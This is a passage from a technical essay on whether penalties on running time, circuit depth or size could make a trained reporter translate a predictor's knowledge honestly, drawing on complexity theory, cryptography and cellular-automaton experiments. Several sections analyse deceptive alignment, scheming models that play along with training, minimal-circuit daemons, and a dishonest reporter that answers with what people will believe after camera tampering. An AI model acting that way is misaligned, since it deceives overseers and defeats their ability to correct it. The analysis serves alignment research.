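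The law itself need not be deep. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if running it on a computer sets off a long computation, whether or not the object contains evidence that the computation took place. The 18 bits of Life's rules fit this description. He also calls one object deep *relative to* another if every near-shortest program that computes the first from the second is slow. A translator could be deep relative to a compact law. The law and a few facts might determine the whole translator, as in the plan to find diamonds among quarks, but deriving it might take an enormous number of steps.

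By Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. If the compact law and the facts are shallow and the translator is deep, the long computation must happen either during training or each time the reporter answers.

Depth keeps *d* and *s* separate. Bennett considers this an advantage because it avoids an arbitrary exchange rate between the amount of computation and the strength of the evidence for it. A regularizer has to assign each reporter a single number, so its designer has to choose a rate.

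### A slow translator and a fast simulator

Suppose the translator takes 10^13 steps per answer and the simulator takes 10^9. A linear penalty of one bit per million steps adds 10 million bits to the translator's total and 1,000 to the simulator's. With the program lengths used earlier, 1,000,000 bits for the translator and 100,000 for the simulator, time accounts for most of the difference between the totals.

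Levin's cost adds log₂ 10^13, or about 43 bits, for the translator's running time and about 30 bits for the simulator's. This 13-bit difference is trivial beside the 900,000-bit difference in length. Even rewriting both reporters in another programming language can change their relative lengths by more than 13 bits.

For small objects this helps the translator. If it is at least 14 bits shorter than the simulator, it has the lower cost even when it is 10,000 times slower. But the logarithm also shrinks any advantage in speed that the translator might have. Christiano and colleagues hoped for training questions on which imitating people takes far more computation than translating. To offset the translator's extra 900,000 bits of length, such questions would have to make the simulator 2^900,000 times slower than the translator. Even 10^30 steps, far more than anyone could run for one answer,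 add only about 100 bits to a reporter's cost, so among reporters that developers could run, Levin's cost is in practice a penalty on length.

### Searching for a pattern instead of storing it

In a second example, the translator stores a description of how a cell pattern behaves instead of the pattern itself, then tries candidates until one behaves that way. A brute-force search for a pattern of *n* cells may have to try 2^*n* candidates, which adds *n* bits of log time. Storing the pattern would have added *n* bits of length. Levin's cost is slightly higher for the search because it also includes the length of the description and the time taken by each test.

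The glider shows the same trade-off on a small scale. One in 32 of the patterns in a 3-by-3 square is a glider, so specifying one takes five bits. Searching in random order instead takes about 30 tries on average, which also adds about five bits because Levin's cost counts the logarithm of running time. If each try takes 500 cell updates, the search adds another nine bits.

A pure length penalty ignores search time, so the honest reporter could in principle be described by listing a few hundred answers that no human knows and searching for a reporter that gives them all. Levin's cost also counts running time, which makes this program's cost about the same number of bits as that of the reporter it finds. Putting universal search inside the translator doesn't lower the cost either. The search would reach the best pattern-finding program only after a time whose logarithm equals that program's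 own Levin cost, so the translator might as well contain the program.

Searching for a pattern instead of storing it saves bits only if the search is faster than brute force. Suppose a pattern of a million cells consists of 25,000 parts of 40 cells each, and the translator can recognise each part by its own behavior. Finding the parts one at a time takes 25,000 × 2^40 tries. At 1,000 steps per try, the search adds about 65 bits of log time, whereas storing the pattern would take a million bits. The translator must also describe what each part does. The builder of the Caterpillar used this kind of structure when he assembled the spaceship from handmade parts. There is no such saving if the pattern can be recognised only as a whole.

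Small searches add very little to Levin's total, because the formula sums the steps before taking the logarithm. If a translator already needs 10^13 steps to answer, searching for another 10^13 steps adds only one bit.

A reporter that searches once and stores the result can answer quickly from then on. The length penalty counts the result if it is stored in the reporter's parameters, but the reporter can avoid both penalties by storing it in memory that neither one covers.

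### Which exchange rate?

Levin's rate of one bit per doubling of running time is right for someone who finds programs by universal search. Gradient descent doesn't find networks that way, so the argument for that rate doesn't apply to a trained reporter. A penalty linear in running time has a more practical justification, since developers pay for computation by the step. But the number of bits per step is then a free choice, and a rate that favors the translator over the simulator may favor something worse than either.

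In the case Christiano and colleagues hoped for, the simulator is slower than the translator, taking 10^13 steps against 10^9. A third candidate is a lookup table that stores the training answers. If it keeps a 30-bit fingerprint of each question and one bit for the answer, 10,000 questions take 310,000 bits, and finding an entry might take 100 steps.

| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps per answer | Levin's cost | Cost at one bit per 10 million steps |
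|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1,000,000 | 10^9 | 1,000,030 | 1,000,100 |
| Simulator | 100,000 | 10^13 | 100,043 | 1,100,000 |
| Table, 10,000 questions | 310,000 | 100 | 310,007 | 310,000 |
| Table, 100,000 questions | 3,100,000 | 100 | 3,100,007 | 3,100,000 |

Under the linear rate, the translator scores better than the simulator, but with 10,000 training questions a lookup table scores better than both. The table answers every training question correctly and is useless for any other. With 100,000 questions, the table is so long that the translator scores best. Needing that many questions conflicts with the plan to use few, so that people and their AI assistants could put a great deal of work into each label. If developers penalized only running time, a table would score best however many questions they used.

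A strong penalty on running time can also make the predictor worse. If half of a Life grid stays empty throughout training, the shortest predictor applies the rules everywhere, but a faster one skips the empty half and fails as soon as a glider arrives there. The penalty would also favor a predictor that tracks gliders as whole objects over one that updates every cell. That predictor would be easy to translate from, since its concepts are close to human ones. But it would miss the machine that imitates a glider, which is the kind of deception the owner most needs to know about.

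Evan Hubinger draws a similar warning from experiments on *double descent*. As networks get larger, their performance on new data first improves, then becomes very poor around the size at which they can just fit the training data, then improves again. If smaller networks count as faster, choosing the fastest network that fits the training data means choosing one of roughly the size that performs worst on new data. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), which quotes this argument, replies that a moderate preference for speed need not hurt performance much and lets developers train on more examples for the same money. The argument also assumes that smaller networks are faster, but a wider network performs more operations without needing more of them in sequence.

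### Time-bounded length and one-way functions

Measuring the length term is a separate difficulty, closely connected to cryptography. A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it with more than a negligible chance of success. Private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible only if such functions exist.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, set a fixed time limit instead of adding a penalty for running time. They write K^*t*(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps, where *t* is a polynomial in the length of *x*. They prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^*t* is *mildly hard on average*. This means that there is a fixed polynomial *q* such that every efficient algorithm gets K^*t* wrong on at least a fraction 1/*q*(*n*) of strings of length *n*, for all sufficiently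 large *n*.

One direction of the proof constructs a function that takes a number *l* and a string of bits, runs the first *l* bits as a program for *t* steps, and outputs *l* together with whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert this function could find the shortest program for *x* by trying each *l* in turn, so if K^*t* is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. The seed and the generator together give a short description of the output, whereas a random string almost never has one. An algorithm that always computed K^*t* correctly could therefore tell the generator's outputs from random strings. An algorithm that is only usually right might fail on all of the outputs, since they are rare among strings of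 their length. Liu and Pass rule this out with a generator that preserves nearly all the randomness of its seed. *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* proves a similar equivalence for Levin's own Kt.

So if encryption is secure, no efficient procedure can reliably measure time-bounded description length. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem similarly. But the theorem is about random strings, and a trained network is far from random, so practical measures might still work well on networks. For random strings, the length of the string itself is an easy estimate that is nearly always close. The estimate fails on the rare strings that have much shorter descriptions, and a developer who wants to know whether a long translator has a short equivalent is asking about such a case.

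One-way functions also undermine the calculation behind the specificity credit, which assumed that knowing the reporter saves as many bits in describing the predictor as knowing the predictor saves in describing the reporter. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a 1993 result by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails for time-bounded descriptions if one-way functions exist. If *y* is the output of a one-way function on input *x*, a short program quickly computes *y* from *x*, but a fast program that recovers *x* from *y* may have to store much of *x*. Similarly, a compact law might be easy to read off from its translator's patterns, while deriving the patterns from the law takes too long. Developers who limit running time therefore can't use the credit instead of measuring how many bits the reporter takes once the predictor is given.

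### Would a speed penalty prevent deception?

Most of the debate about speed priors in AI safety concerns *deceptive* models, which have goals their developers did not intend and behave well in training so that training will not change those goals. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger made the case for worrying about them. According to the summary in *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, deceptive models are simpler than honest ones but use more computation. They can be simpler because many goals give a model a reason to behave well in training, so the goal can be one that takes few bits to state. They use more computation because they have to work out what training rewards and why they should comply. Hubinger doubts that developers could prevent deception by penalising computation, because models trained to use less of it would perform worse.

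*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three designs. The honest model stores a goal close to the one its developers intended and pursues it. The simple deceptive model stores the simplest possible goal and works out again in every episode that it has to pass training and how to do so. The fast deceptive model stores both goals and a test for whether it is still in training, such as whether anyone has published the factors of a certain very large number. It is both longer and slower than the honest model, so it receives a larger penalty however length is weighted against running time. The simple deceptive model is shorter but slower than the honest one, so the comparison depends on whether storing a fact adds more to the penalty than deriving it again.

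The post argues that deriving a fact usually takes more resources than storing it, because any search for it has to consider other candidates. Under Levin's cost, this holds only when the search takes up most of the running time. Suppose the fact is one of a million possibilities, so that storing it takes 20 bits. If the model does nothing else, trying all of them at one step each also adds 20 bits. But if the task already takes a billion steps, the extra million add only about 0.0014 bits. The deceptive model, which derives the fact, then has a Levin cost almost 20 bits lower than a model that stores it.

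The same problem affects the numbers in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them, or about 0.1% of its computation, to decide to play along with training. A concept such as honesty probably takes up at most a million of the model's trillion parameters, so leaving it out of the model's goal saves at most 0.0001% of them. Carlsmith thinks the actual saving is much smaller, because a deceptive model has to understand what its developers want too. Its goal can then point to a concept it already has, and choosing a simpler concept to point to might save 50 parameters.

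Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of a deceptive model's extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. He compares percentages, which in effect treats 0.1% of the computation as equivalent to 0.1% of the parameters, or a billion of them. Levin's cost adds only 0.0014 bits for the same extra computation, so a goal that is simpler by even one bit would outweigh it. The conclusion therefore depends on how computation is weighted against simplicity, and neither weighting comes from a measurement of gradient descent's biases. Carlsmith also warns that other influences, such as how early developers stop training, could outweigh differences this small.

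A deceptive model might have to do much more than decide to play along, since it may need to check repeatedly whether it is safe to act on its real goal while its developers set traps for it. Carlsmith compares it to a murderer who has to invent a consistent account of the evening, when an innocent person can just remember it. The argument for penalising the running time of reporters is similar, because the translator looks up what happened, while the simulator has to construct a story that people would believe.

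But the two cases differ because a deceptive model has to perform the training task as well as an honest one would, and also scheme. Any time limit that lets it succeed should therefore let an honest model succeed too. The 2022 post uses this in a training method that starts with very little thinking time and adds more only until the model performs well. But a human simulator never has to translate the predictor's state. In a world with compact laws, that translation may take more computation than anything else the honest reporter does, so a tight time limit can exclude the honest reporter and leave the simulator.

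Another 2022 post, *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, also argues that penalizing the computation used in training disfavors deception. The effect depends on how developers measure that computation. A limit on the maximum time per input leaves a model with spare steps on easy inputs, which it could use to scheme, whereas a penalty on average time applies to every input. Both measures are less effective if a model can carry information from one episode to the next, because it can work out once that it should play along and then look up that conclusion in almost no additional time.

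## Penalties on circuit depth and on late variables

Developers could penalize circuit depth (the longest chain of dependent steps) or circuit size (the total number of logic gates) instead of running time. Suppose two programs report whether a row of 1,024 cells contains a live one. The first reads from left to right and stops at the first live cell. The second combines the cells in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one result remains. If a random half of the cells are alive, the first program stops after about two cells on average, while the second always performs 1,023 operations. As circuits, both programs need 1,023 gates, because a circuit has a fixed set of gates and can't stop early. The first circuit is 1,023 gates deep, and the second is ten gates deep. Penalizing running time therefore favors the first program, penalizing depth favors the second, and penalizing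 size favors neither.

### Charging for what the predictor computes late

Christiano and colleagues also propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, then penalizing it for all the computation that went into them. The predictor computes the forecast video last, because no further computation is needed after it. A human simulator needs that video, while a direct translator needs only the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier.

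Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears long afterwards. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it. The simulator can't answer until the end of the video is available, because a person's answer depends on whether the screen tears before then.

This can reverse the result of an ordinary running-time penalty. Suppose the predictor computes 10^13 variables at one step each, in the order of events, and reaches the theft 40% of the way through. A translator that reads one in a thousand of the variables computed so far needs 4 × 10^9 steps of its own, four times as many as the 10^9 steps of human inference. With the predictor's work included, the translator's total is about 4 × 10^12 steps and the simulator's about 10^13. (Levin's cost would reduce this advantage to 1.3 bits.)

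The penalty also has to count the reporter's own steps. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the whole computation without penalty.

Christiano and colleagues combine the two penalties with a change to the reporter's inputs. When a predictor samples its variables one after another, each variable is a fixed function of the earlier ones and some random noise. Developers give the reporter the noise, the first part of the video and the planned actions, but none of the variables, and penalize its running time. To use a late variable, the reporter has to recompute everything the variable depends on.

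The pseudocode takes the noise from a model conditioned on the video's ending but does not give that ending to the reporter, so the reporter may be unable to reconstruct the same events. A working version could generate each episode from its beginning and have people label the resulting video.

The proposal also assumes that the predictor computes the theft before the final picture, which a trained network may not do. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from an image classifier and measured how early in the network a linear readout could recover each one. During training, the features that mattered most for the classifier's decisions became readable at earlier layers. In a video predictor, the features that matter most might describe the picture on the camera instead of the theft behind the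 screen. Fel and colleagues also found that simple features tend to reach later layers through connections that bypass intermediate layers. A reporter may therefore read a variable at a much later layer than the one that computed it, which is a reason to penalize recomputation instead of the number of layers.

A predictor might also reconstruct the theft only when it has to forecast the tear in the screen, and the theft would then be one of its latest variables. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a model with a complete record of the world can update it with little computation, whereas a model that loses track of a hidden object has to replay events from the last reliable observation. Current video models are trained mainly to reconstruct the next frame, which does little to reward tracking hidden objects.

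### A robber who tampers first

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample works even if the predictor follows events in order. Because using late variables is penalized, the reporter does best to read from the beginning and stop once further computation is unlikely to improve its answer enough to justify the added penalty. It can also look for an argument that already settles the answer, perhaps by running a faster, rougher simulation. If the rest of the predictor's computation takes 6 × 10^12 steps and the search takes 10^10, the search saves time on average whenever it succeeds more than once in 600 attempts.

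An honest reporter says that the diamond is in the room only after finding an argument that it will be there. A dishonest reporter can stop sooner by also accepting an argument that people will *believe* it is there. This gives the right answers in training, where people believe what is true. For instance, a harmless fault might freeze the picture early in an episode when nobody comes near the vault. The dishonest reporter can answer as soon as the picture freezes, while the honest one has to keep checking for robbers.

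Suppose a very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the robber controls the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether the robber will take it. The dishonest reporter stops at that point and says that the diamond is in the room. The vault's own actions could tamper with the camera in the same way, since the search for highly rated plans would favor tampering that the reporter does not mention.

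Developers could try to remove every training episode in which the predictor settles people's beliefs before it settles the facts. The dishonest stopping rule would then save no time in training, and its extra instructions would make the reporter longer. But to find these episodes, developers would need to know the order in which the predictor settles the facts, and they cannot yet read that order from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues think training could select the dishonest rule if it ever helps on the training set.

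### Laws that shallow circuits cannot follow

A compact law might seem to rule out such early stopping because each state of the world depends on the one before, and complexity theory gives this idea some support. A serial computer that follows the rules of the Game of Life needs about 1.3 billion cell updates to predict one cell 1,000 steps ahead. A parallel computer can update all the relevant cells at once and finish in 1,000 rounds. The open question is whether any method needs far fewer rounds than steps.

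P is the class of problems that a serial computer can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class that circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth of at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400. A problem is *P-complete* if it is in P and every other problem in P can be converted into it by a computation that parallelizes well. If any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be. Nobody has ruled this out, but *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, which proves that predicting simple models of fluids is P-complete, says that P = NC would be almost as surprising as P = NP.

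Rule 110 is an automaton on a single row of cells. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Eight bits specify the whole rule. Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting *t* of its steps is P-complete. Their proof shows that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with only a polynomial slowdown. Earlier constructions had an exponential slowdown, which is too large for a proof of P-completeness. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), no simpler automaton is known to have a P-complete prediction problem.

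Griffeath and Moore's *Life Without Death is P-complete* proves the same for a variant of the Game of Life in which live cells never die. Some small patterns grow into long, straight "ladders", which can serve as wires. A ladder stands for "true" and its absence for "false". A ladder *b* that is already in place blocks ladder *a*, so *a* continues only if *a* is true and *b* is false. This is enough to build NOT, AND and OR gates, and eight blocking collisions let two signals cross. A circuit of *n* gates needs about *n*² steps and *n*³ cells. If a shallow circuit could predict the automaton, a shallow circuit could therefore also evaluate any logic circuit, which is the standard P-complete problem.

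The result also holds for Conway's original rules. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (2023) describes Life as intrinsically universal, which means that fixed-size blocks of Life cells can simulate single cells of any other two-dimensional automaton. If the blocks simulate Life Without Death, a shallow circuit for predicting Life would also predict Life Without Death. Wolfram Science likewise states that prediction is P-complete for any standard universal automaton. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) gives a formally verified circuit for simulating Life within Life itself.

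*Playing Games with Algorithms* reports that another question about Life, whether a pattern confined to a bounded region ever dies out, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains P and is probably larger. But a predictor that forecasts a fixed number of steps does not have to answer that question.

Some compact laws are easy to parallelize. Rule 90 also takes eight bits to specify, and it makes a cell alive if exactly one of its two neighbors was alive one step earlier. After 1,024 steps, a cell is alive if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was alive at the start, and the same shortcut works for every power of two. Any forecast of up to a million steps therefore takes at most 20 jumps. Griffeath and Moore mention other automata with similar shortcuts, including some with more complicated algebra.

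Even for a P-complete law, the theorem does not rule out a circuit that predicts *t* steps in √*t* rounds, such as a million steps in 1,000 rounds, because √*t* grows faster than any power of log *t*. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* leaves open whether a speedup of this size is possible.

The theorem is also about the worst case. The hard inputs are grids on which someone has built a circuit, whereas simple arithmetic can predict a lone glider a million steps ahead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most inputs that occur in practice, or give good enough approximations. The robber's camera shows a frozen picture, which is easy to forecast however complicated the events in the room are, so a compact law does not stop the dishonest reporter from answering early.

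### Depth penalties on the predictor and the reporter

If developers penalize the predictor's depth, they may lose the compact law. A Life predictor can be shallower if it looks up several steps at a time in a table. The state of a cell one step ahead depends on nine cells, so the table has 2^9 = 512 entries. Two steps ahead, the state depends on 25 cells, so the table has about 34 million entries. Three steps ahead, it depends on 49 cells, and the table has about 560 trillion. A short program could generate any of these tables, but a network that stored one of the larger ones in its weights would be enormous.

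Cleverer methods might do better than a table, but for a P-complete law, no polynomial-size circuit can be correct on all inputs with only polylogarithmic depth unless P = NC. A strong depth penalty would therefore tend to produce a predictor that is either huge or wrong on some inputs, possibly including the elaborate tampering that the owner most needs to know about.

A depth penalty on the reporter is more promising, because the reporter reads a state that the predictor has already computed. A direct translator therefore doesn't have to repeat the serial work of following the law, unless developers make it start from the noise. To recognize the Caterpillar, it can compare all 1.4 billion cells of the spaceship's box with its stored pattern at once, then combine the results in pairs in 31 rounds. Doubling the number of cells adds only one round, so the number of variables matters far less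 than under a running-time penalty.

The advantage is smaller if the simulator is shallow too. The simulator may need a long chain of steps when a person has to work out how one event in a long video led to the next, but a person can answer many training questions at a glance. Developers would again need questions that are hard for a simulator, this time because they require many sequential steps.

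A penalty on depth alone also does not limit width. A lookup table for 10,000 training questions can compare a question's fingerprint with every entry at once and return the stored answer in about 20 rounds. A human simulator could similarly consider a vast number of possible explanations in parallel. To exclude such reporters, developers would have to penalize size or description length as well, which would again penalize the translator for its long stored patterns.

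### Can the smallest circuit have goals of its own?

Much of the discussion of circuit size in AI safety concerns models with unintended goals. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a *daemon*, a system that pursues its own goals and predicts well only because this currently serves them. Christiano suspects that it can't, because if a circuit works out that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict. This argument is hard to turn into a proof because the daemon's computation might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the smaller circuit.

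A commenter on the post raised human evolution as a difficulty. People want tasty food and friends, which used to help them leave descendants, and pursuing them directly takes less computation than working out each time what would maximize descendants. A minimal circuit might adopt substitute goals like these for the same reason, and keep pursuing them in situations where they do harm. Christiano agreed, and limited the argument to systems that predict well as a means to some other end.

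*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that even these systems can be minimal circuits. The smallest circuit for a large set of tasks, such as classifying an image according to some training examples, may contain a learning procedure that finds a suitable model for each task and then runs it. The penalty makes the whole circuit small, but the learning procedure may select its models by some other standard, such as simplicity, and one of those models may be deceptive. Hubinger then combines all the tasks into a single task that begins by choosing one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it is deceptive in at least one case.

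Most of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. One commenter noted that the formal proof uses no property of deception or learning, so it would work equally well for any other behavior. Another asked why a minimal circuit would learn a solution when it could have the right one built in. Hubinger answers that built-in solutions take more gates with every new task, so a learning procedure eventually becomes smaller. This answer is stronger for circuit size than for running time, because a program can skip the parts of a table of built-in solutions that it doesn't need.

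A later comment on Christiano's post calls Hubinger's argument "reasonably convincing" but expresses some hope for applying the penalty at both levels. If people know why they should trust models found by a safe search, they can give better ratings to a circuit that uses the same kind of search internally. The comment says it is totally unclear whether this would work.

Reporters could have a similar problem. A reporter might contain a procedure that trains a smaller model to answer each kind of question. A size penalty on the whole reporter would favor a compact training procedure, but the model it trains could still imitate people.

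### The depth limits of transformers

Developers already limit depth when they use a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It processes its input in a fixed number of layers, and within a layer it handles all parts of the input in parallel. Liu and colleagues summarize earlier proofs that a transformer with fixed depth, fixed numerical precision and polynomial width can solve only problems in TC⁰. This is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. (A majority gate outputs "true" when more than half of its inputs are true.)

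TC⁰ is part of NC, as the list of classes in *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?* (2019) shows. So unless P = NC, no transformer of this kind can correctly predict, in a single pass, Rule 110 or the Game of Life for every starting state and number of steps. This limit concerns what happens as inputs grow, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular 100-layer network can predict 50 steps on a small grid. That would take an experiment with direct and looped networks.

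A language model can relax the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each new word becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words can apply up to about 100,000 layers in sequence. Liu and colleagues list recurrent networks and networks that repeat their layers as other designs that can solve serial problems. Repeated passes are not always enough, however, since Liu and colleagues also prove that diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise, remain in TC⁰ however many steps they take, provided that the network inside them is in TC⁰.

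A predictor that makes only one pass is therefore poorly suited to a compact law whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. It would have to use shortcuts that work on typical inputs, and its internal state might not contain the step-by-step history assumed in the Life example. A predictor that writes out its reasoning or repeats its layers could follow the law faithfully.

The limit also affects reporters. A few layers could be enough for a translator that mostly compares patterns, but might be too few for a simulator that has to imitate long human deliberation. But Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn both quick heuristics and slower, more general procedures, and fall back on the heuristics when they have too little computation for the slower procedures. A reporter with very few layers might therefore learn a crude imitation of human answers that works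 on the easy training questions.

Written reasoning would also make the late-variable penalty easier to apply, since developers could penalize the reporter based on how far it reads before answering. This would still depend on the predictor writing down the theft, and a predictor can forecast the video correctly without mentioning every fact it used.

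## Neural networks trained on data from simple rules

The counterexamples to penalties assume a predictor that stores a compact law and runs it, so its whole description takes 18 or 200 bits. But developers train predictors with limited compute, and a network without enough compute to follow the law step by step needs shortcuts. If it stores many shortcuts, its description is much longer than the law, and an honest reporter could earn more specificity credit for helping to describe the network.

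In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks store when they learn from data generated by simple rules. They call this quantity *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity".

### The length of the best affordable predictor

Let *X* be a random dataset and *T* a limit on computation. Finzi and colleagues consider every program *P* that can, within *T* steps, compute the probability of any given dataset and also generate datasets with those probabilities. They pick the program *P*\* that minimizes

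length(*P*) + average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)

The second term is the number of bits it takes to record the data for someone who already has the program. The two terms, at the minimum, define the two quantities:

epiplexity S_T(*X*) = length(*P*\*)

time-bounded entropy H_T(*X*) = average of log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)

Epiplexity is therefore the length of the best predictor that fits the compute limit, and time-bounded entropy is what that predictor cannot predict. A million coin flips have a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A strictly alternating sequence has very little of either.

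Pseudorandom bits are effectively coin flips to a predictor limited to polynomial time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any such predictor, the bits have nearly maximal entropy and almost constant epiplexity. Yet the bits have a small time-bounded description length, the measure Liu and Pass studied, because the description can include the seed, which the predictor doesn't have.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights would exaggerate its length, especially for a large network that has learned little. The simpler of two alternatives measures the area between the training curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per token to 0.5 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is a triangle of 250,000 bits. The more rigorous method trains a student network on text sampled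 from a teacher network and adds up the bits needed at each step to specify the sample to the student. The area method usually gives a figure several times larger, though the two methods rank datasets by epiplexity in mostly the same order. The area method also relies on the symmetry between descriptions that underlies the specificity credit, and that symmetry can fail under a time limit.

Both methods need a complete training run. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither naturally gives the low-compute, differentiable signal for each batch of data that developers would need to use epiplexity as a penalty during training.

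### Three laws of eight bits each

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on three automata of the same one-row, eight-bit kind as Rule 110. Each network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They first ran each random row for 1,000 steps to get past the atypical early behavior. For each rule, they trained networks with one to nine layers and widths from 16 to 512, and estimated both quantities for a test set of 100 million tokens.

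| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | soon reaches its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | does not improve | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbor, so after 48 steps the pattern has moved 48 places and is otherwise unchanged. A network only has to learn to copy it with that shift. Rule 54 produces gliders that travel and collide, and a network can keep learning about them for a long time.

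With rule 30, the number of steps matters more than the rule. In another experiment, transformers learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 as well as possible, but did no better than chance at 48 steps. An honest reporter attached to the 48-step network would have nothing to translate, because the network can't predict the outcome. The worst-case game excludes such cases, since it requires a predictor that has the information.

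A predictor may also need procedures that the law doesn't contain. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps from 32 starting cells and hid up to five of those cells from the networks. Hiding *h* cells leaves 2^*h* possible starting rows. The networks eventually predicted as well as the missing information allowed, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with *h*. This is consistent with a strategy of trying every possible row and discarding those that conflict with the part of the answer already revealed. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, although the rule stayed the same. The SmartVault's predictor also has only a partial view of its world and has to infer what happened in the room from video.

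These measurements cover only transformers, but epiplexity is defined over all programs. A program that implements rule 54 can compute the correct answer for one row with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, or about 5 billion for the whole test set. A transformer with only 10,000 parameters would use about 2 trillion operations to process the same set. So the best program within the compute limit is a few lines long, and the true epiplexity of the rule 54 data is tiny. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to transformers among their sources of error and expect such errors to be small in most cases, but for rule 54 the error must be large. The experiment still measures what matters for a reporter, which has to read whatever gradient descent actually put in the network.

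### Jumping ahead or working through the steps

In a further experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the result of applying rule 54 for 64 steps. Direct networks produced only the final row, while looped networks produced 16 rows at four-step intervals, ending with the same final row. The networks had widths from 16 to 128 and between one and 32 layers. The intermediate rows counted toward both the compute and the description length. For each amount of compute, they looked for the network with the shortest total description, which included both the network and the data it could not predict.

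With little compute, direct networks had the shorter total. As compute grew, the total shrank while epiplexity rose, so the best network stored more. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning to recognize more kinds of gliders and more of their collisions. Past a certain amount of compute, the looped networks suddenly did better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned to apply a short rule repeatedly.

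Networks that wrote out two, four or eight rows did no better than direct ones, probably because extra rows help only when each jump between them is short enough to be easy. A cell's state four steps ahead depends on nine cells, which have 512 possible arrangements. Eight steps ahead it depends on 17 cells, with 131,072 arrangements, and 16 steps ahead on 33 cells, with more than 8 billion.

The same figures leave some doubt about whether the looped networks learned a table for the 512 arrangements or the eight-bit rule and a way to apply it four times. Either would be short compared with a long list of gliders and collisions. Finzi and colleagues inferred the short rule from the drop in description length and did not look for it in the weights.

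In chess, too, a longer program can save time. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that searched every continuation would play perfectly, but the search would take too long to finish. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. It learned their values using only the rules and games against itself, so the extra length came from computation.

Finzi and colleagues define an *emergent* law by comparing two predictors, one with much less compute than the other. The law is emergent if both predictors need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the one with less compute needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference in length grows with the grid. They expect the Game of Life to meet this definition but have not proved it.

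### Can training find the rules of Life?

A network may fail to learn a compact law even when it has enough layers and weights to compute it. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) built a convolutional network (one that applies the same weights at every position) that predicts *n* steps of Life exactly. It has 2*n* + 1 layers and 23*n* + 2 weights, so one step takes 25 weights. They set these weights by hand, then tested whether training could find equally good ones.

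They trained 64 networks of each size on a million random boards and counted a network as successful only if it made no mistakes. With the minimal design, about 4.7% of the networks learned to predict one step, and none learned to predict two or more. More than half succeeded at one step when the layers were at least three times as wide as necessary, and at two steps when they were four times as wide, which takes 453 weights instead of 48. For three to five steps, fewer than half succeeded even at 24 times the minimal width.

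The success of small networks depended heavily on their random starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of a single weight in a starting set that had led to success, training failed about 20% of the time. If gradient descent needs spare weights to find a law, a penalty on weights must be removed before gradient descent can find the short version, or the penalty may prevent the network from learning the law at all.

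Later work has made parts of the task easier. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) studied how the choice of training boards affects minimal networks, but none of them learned three or more steps. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that polynomial activation functions help networks learn a single step. The outcome in Life rises and then falls as the number of live neighbors increases, and a polynomial can follow this curve more directly than the standard activation functions.

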